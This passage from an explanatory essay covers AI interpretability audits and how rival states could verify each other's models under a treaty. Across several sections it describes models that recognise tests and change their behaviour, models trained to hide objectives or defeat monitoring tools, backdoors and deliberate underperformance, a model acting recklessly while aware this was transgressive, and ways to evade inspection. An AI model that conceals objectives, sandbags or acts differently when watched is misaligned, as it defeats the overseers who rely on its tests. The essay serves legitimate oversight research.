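This is partly because a dictionary throws information away. In the two-number example at the start, a high penalty on features led the sparse autoencoder to rebuild the activation (1, 3) as (1.8, 2.4). A probe for casual wording, with weights (−0.8, 0.6), gives −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 on the original and −1.44 + 1.44 = 0 on the rebuilt version. Similarly, Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on the real model's rebuilt activations also did significantly worse on new kinds of request.

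The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though Google DeepMind released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 the same year. Other work supports the team's doubts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no way to consistently improve simpler detectors by adding sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

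Marks objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe at recognising a concept for which researchers already have labelled examples. His objection is fair for audits, because nobody can collect examples of an objective before knowing what it is. Smith and colleagues still considered sparse autoencoders promising for investigating mysterious behaviour. Their result suggests that probes could monitor a known danger with fewer resources, and a probe also reveals less to an inspector than a dictionary does.

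### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers have since turned increasingly to tools that answer in ordinary language, also with mixed results. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They chose a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

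An AI pipeline looked for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompt to find the cause. When Gemma made a coding mistake, for example, the pipeline renamed the misleading parameters to test whether they had caused it. A second AI, usually Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some versions saw only the conversation, while others could also query the studied model's activations through one of the tools.

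None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were already visible in the conversation, and the output almost never indicated that one caused the other. The result held for two target models and three families of predictors.

This is the most direct evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over, but the task also changed from uncovering a secret to predicting the effect of an edit, and most of the behaviours were simple. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable where no other evidence exists, but they advise treating causal claims that rest on such tools as only suggestive.

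Interpretability has helped to explain at least one fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. But the fault was visible from the start, and the researchers needed the training data to confirm their explanation.

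### Models that recognise a test

Developers now use these methods before releasing a model. The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with its models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes from the model's internals that, while carrying out some reckless actions, the model is aware that they are transgressive.

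Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every behavioural test. An auditor can ask the model whether it noticed the test, but cannot assume it will answer honestly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. They read descriptions of 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation as aware if any description referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. The measure can miss awareness. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

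White-box access also lets researchers find the internal direction that represents being tested, subtract it and see whether the model behaves differently, which they cannot do by questioning the model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring and suppressing the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internals largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

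The problem seems to be growing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review the conversations from its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of these conversations received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how awareness changes what the model does, or by how much. The score is also a claim about causes, and Karvonen and colleagues found that reading activations is weak evidence for such claims. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

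### What a rival would withhold

The auditors in these experiments had advantages that an auditor from a rival state would mostly lack.

| Condition | How it helped | Would a rival state provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative developer | It supplied tools and let auditors check their explanations | No, and it might train the model to defeat the tools |
| Genuine weights | Every white-box tool depends on them | Only if the model is open-weight or an agreement requires it |
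| Training data | Search could find the invented study, and data confirmed the cause of the Russian answers | Very unlikely, because it contains trade secrets and may reveal political choices |
| An earlier version of the model | Auditors can see what later training changed | Sometimes, since Alibaba publishes some of its base models |
| A flaw planted by researchers | It gave the auditors a definite answer to find | No, because nobody has a list of a model's natural flaws |

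Planting a flaw can also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* therefore subtracts the original weights from the altered ones and keeps only the direction in which they changed most. If training changed one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, this would preserve 9 / 9.01, or 99.9%, of the total squared change. If a flaw had developed gradually and changed both directions by 1, the same step would preserve only half. In a real model, with thousands of directions, it might preserve very little.

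A developer that wants to hide something can do more than the researchers did. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but did not train them to deceive sparse autoencoders or activation oracles. Even so, on the models trained on documents, penalising confessions was enough to make white-box tools hinder audits on average instead of helping. A state could train a model against the published tools until they showed nothing unusual, much as a model can learn to move its refusal signal away from a probe. It could also plant a backdoor, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure their tool would detect, because a model may be unable to describe its own trigger.

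Withholding the weights would be simpler still. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. So although black-box tools did well in AuditBench, an inspector may still need white-box access, particularly to check whether a rival's model is stronger than it appears.

Rival states could test auditing methods together without giving each other access to their own models. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models, along with the agent, the scoring system and a set of smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese laboratory could hide an objective in an open-weight model and challenge an American team to find it, then switch roles. Each side would have a reason to hide its objective as well as it could, whereas researchers testing their own tools may not have one.

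## Inspecting a rival state's closed model under a treaty

The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese inspector could examine one only with American consent, and the United States would presumably want similar access in return. No state has yet let a rival do this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out much of how such an inspection could proceed.

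Both reports are mostly about chips. Scher and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not training a very large model, and confirming that an evaluation of a model is authentic. Only the last involves examining a model. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, divide verification into four questions.

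| Question | Main technical ways to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the state train and use its declared models as it claims? | Rerunning random samples of the work |
| Do those models have the agreed properties? | Any test of the model that both sides accept |
| Are known data centres doing undeclared work? | Comparing the chips' total activity with the declared work |
| Are there hidden data centres? | Tracking chips from the factory onwards |

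Interpretability could help mainly with the question about the models' properties. The six layers of verification in the report's subtitle are security features built into AI chips, devices that tap data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four questions, so that states can combine several in case one fails. Baker and colleagues leave others to choose the tests for the model.

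They also point out that a state determined to cheat will cheat where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect a forbidden property in a declared model 95% of the time, but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, they would catch a careful cheat about 40% of the time, and better interpretability would not change that figure.

### A fingerprint of the weights

The inspected state begins by running its model's weights through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. The state can hand over this fingerprint without revealing the model, because nobody can work back from it to the weights. Finding another model with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so if the state later brings weights to the inspection that differ by even one value, the fingerprints won't match.

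However, the state could hand over the fingerprint of a harmless model from the start while its ministries use another, so inspectors also have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to a model in use.

Routine updates also cause a problem, because each one changes the model's fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest keeping a secure record of every change so that inspectors could confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even a small change could affect an interpretability result, so inspectors might have to repeat their analysis.

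### Confirming that the model is in use

Inspectors can use a trusted execution environment to check whether the model they examined is the one in everyday use. This is a protected area of a chip where only approved code runs and nobody outside can read the data. The chip computes a fingerprint of the weights and code it is using and signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored inside it. Inspectors then compare the signed fingerprints from the inspection with those from everyday use.

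Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues share the doubt. They cite a report in which Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The United States and China would also each have reason to distrust chips designed or made by the other. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could sign any fingerprint.

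The alternative depends less on the inspected state's chips. The state logs requests and the model's answers, and inspectors choose some of the requests at random. A computer that both sides trust reruns them with the committed weights. If the new answers differ from the logged ones, the logged answers may have come from a different model.

Suppose a substitute model handles 1% of requests. The chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one of them is

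1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 95% for 300 requests. If the substitute handles only 0.1% of requests, the same sample catches it just 26% of the time. The method is therefore much better at exposing a substitution that affects the general public than one that affects a few officials.

The comparison works best if an honest rerun gives exactly the same answer, but computers don't guarantee this. Chips round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a chip rounds to whole numbers after every step, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles of this kind and a remedy for each. The simplest remedy for rounding is to convert the weights to integers.

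They also suggest checking that both the activations and the final answers match. This uses the model's internals but doesn't require interpretability, because inspectors treat the activations only as evidence that a particular computation took place and don't need to know what they mean.

Tampered code could go undetected even if a rerun matches the original answers exactly. In one attack that Baker and colleagues describe, the declared code swaps in a safer model to answer questions about safety. The rerun would reproduce every answer because it would run the same code. They propose requiring code to follow a standard structure, which makes such a swap harder to hide, and checking it with an AI model or formal mathematical analysis.

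### Undeclared copies

Model weights are easy to copy, so a state could submit one copy for inspection and run another elsewhere, perhaps with its safeguards trained away. Interpretability doesn't solve this problem, because inspectors can't probe a copy they don't know about.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for the computing power that undeclared copies of a model use. Inspectors would estimate how much work a data centre's chips did in total, subtract the declared work they have verified, and see what remains. Suppose they can account for 96% of the work done by 10,000 chips. The other 4% is equivalent to 400 chips running full time. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, 400 could run five undeclared copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs 70 H100s to hold its weights.

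A margin of 4% may also be optimistic. An AI chip may achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. Inspectors who underestimate how efficiently a state uses its chips will overestimate how much chip time the declared work took, and the state could use the difference for hidden work.

Scher and Thiergart propose securing the weights. A state could keep them in one closely monitored data centre, or encrypt them so that only certain chips can decrypt them. More speculatively, a monitored central site could compute one layer of the model for every user. Copies elsewhere would be useless without that site, unless the state could reproduce the missing layer.

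A state may find it harder to control people than files. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and anyone on a project that size could report a violation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. However, a handful of people could run a few secret copies, and Baker and colleagues limit their claims to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Their methods are better suited to a treaty about models with millions of users than to one about a single model for cyberattacks.

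### A facility that both sides trust

Inspectors who have identified the right model must still examine it without taking it away. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" of computers for this purpose. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips, so they know the chips run their test as written. The inspected state controls the surrounding space and can block radio signals, restrict cables and search people as they leave, so it knows its weights stay inside.

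Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried something similar on a smaller scale. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, it used chips' built-in protections to run confidential safety evaluations. All the parties wanted the pilot to succeed, but two rival states might not both want an inspection to succeed.

For evaluations that need access to a model's internals, Scher and Thiergart think a secure building with inspectors inside may be better than protected chips. Interpretability researchers often decide what to do next after seeing a result, but a protected chip runs only code that both sides have approved. In 2024 the protections on Nvidia's H100 also worked only for models that fit on one chip, which ruled out the largest models.

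Each side also has to worry about the software and hardware the other brings into the building. The inspectors' program might leak weights through its results, and a chip might contain a hidden circuit that alters the test. Both sides can read the program in advance. To check the chips, they can take a random sample, strip away the layers one at a time and image each layer under an electron microscope. They can also run the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and compare the results.

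Checking the test in advance creates a risk, because developers who know what it detects can train models to produce misleading results. Baker and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the two sides vet some details openly while inspectors keep others confidential. For an interpretability test, the two sides could agree on the type of probe and the property it should detect, while the inspectors keep their example texts secret until the inspection.

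The inspectors' program could make the probe inside the facility. It would record the model's activations on the example texts, fit the probe, test it on separate texts, apply it to the agreed requests and then erase it. The inspectors would never see the probe's weights, so they could not use them for steering.

A fixed program like this can only confirm a known property. Finding a hidden objective requires an investigator who can follow up on clues, and a human investigator remembers what she has seen. Baker and colleagues consider physically isolating human auditors who volunteer for it, or using AI agents whose memory can be wiped. In 2025 they were unsure when agents would be good enough. Agents have since found some planted flaws, but a treaty would need an agent that both governments trust, which is harder to arrange.

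### What a short result can reveal

Only the agreed result leaves the building after the analysis. A "pass" or "fail" is one bit, so nobody could use it to steal a model like Kimi K3, whose weights total about 45 trillion bits.

Even a few bits of test output can reveal how a developer built a secret model. Suppose the model has between 1 and 128 layers, and the inspectors' program contains a hidden rule that makes the program answer "fail" whenever the number is above 64. Either answer halves the possibilities, and seven such answers identify the number exactly, because 2^7 = 128. The time a test takes can also reveal a model's size. The inspected state can protect itself by checking the program, limiting the number of tests and releasing every result at a fixed time.

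Some interpretability tools produce far too much output for this arrangement. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a natural language autoencoder's 500-token description of one activation could carry about 8,300 bits. Investigators could use such a tool inside the facility, but its descriptions would have to stay there.

When a model fails an inspection, the accused state will want to know why, but the inspectors may be unable to explain without revealing secret details of their test or the model. Baker and colleagues suggest increasing the pressure gradually. The inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious point, then demand more intrusive access, and only later call for partial penalties or a pause in the data centre's work.

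### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors face much the same problem. The radiation from a warhead can show whether it is genuine, but detailed measurements would also reveal its design. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation and passes the data to a sealed computer, which compares them with agreed thresholds. The computer might check that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons grade and that there is more than a certain amount. Inspectors see only a green or red light.

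Another type of barrier compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This corresponds to comparing model fingerprints, and in both cases a state could offer a fake as the reference. Inspectors could reduce that risk by taking the reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, just as they could choose a random server from those running the model for users.

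Inspectors can match two copies of a model more reliably than two warheads, because identical files have the same cryptographic hash, while repeated measurements of even one warhead differ slightly. Deciding what to measure is much harder for a model. Physicists know what radiation plutonium gives off, and a warhead gives it off whether or not anyone is measuring. Nobody has found a comparable signature for a deceptive model, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model can also be copied, so unlike a warhead it can be in several places at once.

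Even with these advantages, no arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to authenticate warheads. American and Soviet negotiators, and later Russian ones, mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to count. The closest equivalent in AI would be a treaty that limits chips or large training runs, and both reports give far more space to these than to examining models.

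Baker and colleagues borrow several simpler practices from nuclear inspections. Officials of the inspected state could accompany inspectors everywhere, cameras could have seals that show tampering, and inspectors could read their instruments on site instead of receiving the data remotely.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose that before an inspection, a government puts the chance that its rival is violating the treaty at 5%. The test wrongly flags 1% of compliant models. It catches 95% of violations if the rival does nothing to hide them, but only 40% if the rival conceals them well. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 such inspections.

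| | Test catches 95% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that raise an alarm | 475 | 200 |
| Violations that pass | 25 | 300 |
| Compliant models that raise an alarm | 95 | 95 |
| Compliant models that pass | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance of a violation after a clean result | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Chance of a violation after an alarm | 83% | 68% |

The probability of a violation after a clean result is the number of violations that pass divided by the total number of cases that pass, which is 25 / 9,430 for the better test and 300 / 9,705 for the weaker one. The better test reduces the probability to about a nineteenth of its value before testing, while the weaker one reduces it by less than half.

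The inspecting government would not know which column applied to its inspection. Researchers can measure how often a test finds flaws they have planted, but not how often it would find one that a hostile state had hidden with the test in mind. The 40% column also applies if the test is excellent but the search for undeclared copies is poor, because a cheating state would keep its violation out of the declared model.

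Repeating the same test would add little, because a model that passes once by concealment will probably pass again. Different kinds of evidence are more useful. If a whistleblower programme independently catches half of all violations, with the same 1% rate of false alarms, clean results from both the programme and the weaker test lower the chance of a violation to about 1.6%. Baker and colleagues want several layers for this reason.

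The weaker test is much less reassuring to a government that already suspects a violation. If the government initially puts the chance of a violation at 50%, it would still put it at 38% after a clean result from the weaker test, compared with 5% after a clean result from the better test.

False alarms would cause problems even between honest states. If inspectors examine 20 compliant models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. In the example with a 5% starting suspicion, about one alarm in six would be false even with the better test. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look, but it would hardly justify sanctions.

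### METR's access to Anthropic

An arrangement between an American company and an American evaluator suggests how much access is possible when the two sides are not enemies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank.

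In August, a METR team began studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

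METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The same fear of helping competitors makes states reluctant to share interpretability findings, and here it limited what a company let an evaluator from its own country publish.

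METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Treaty inspectors would need a similar right, because a government can't judge a clean result without knowing what the other side withheld. METR could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of that report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

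Anthropic let METR's staff see sensitive material and relied on them to keep it confidential. Inspectors from a rival state would report to a government that wants such material, so protection would have to come from the building and the equipment rather than from trust. The inspectors would probably see much less than METR's staff did.

### What governments have proposed

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public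 should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions weights, activations or interpretability. Monitors that read activations could help people tell when a system is going wrong, and independent experts could ask for white-box access. But governments could also agree to the compact on the understanding that experts would test only a model's behaviour. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards, which may be more specific, before the G20 meeting in Miami.

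The EU's code of practice and the Chinese testing standard both provide for work with a model's internals, but neither gives one state the right to inspect another's models.

The closest thing the United States and China have to an AI arms control agreement covers how they use AI. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two countries' presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Inspecting a model could not confirm that either country is keeping this promise, because the weights don't show whether a military has connected the model to its command system.

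A new international inspectorate would also go against what G20 governments currently prefer. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September the members, including the United States and China, favoured existing regulators for AI over new ones. Two states could still inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear treaties.

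The United States and the Soviet Union also tested verification methods together before relying on them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and according to Bucknall and colleagues the experiment helped arms control agreements progress. The United States and China could hold a similar trial using an open-weight model in place of a closed one. Each side would try to substitute a model, run an undeclared copy, tamper with the test or extract the design, while the other tried to stop it. Both would learn how often their safeguards fail without having to reveal a closed model.
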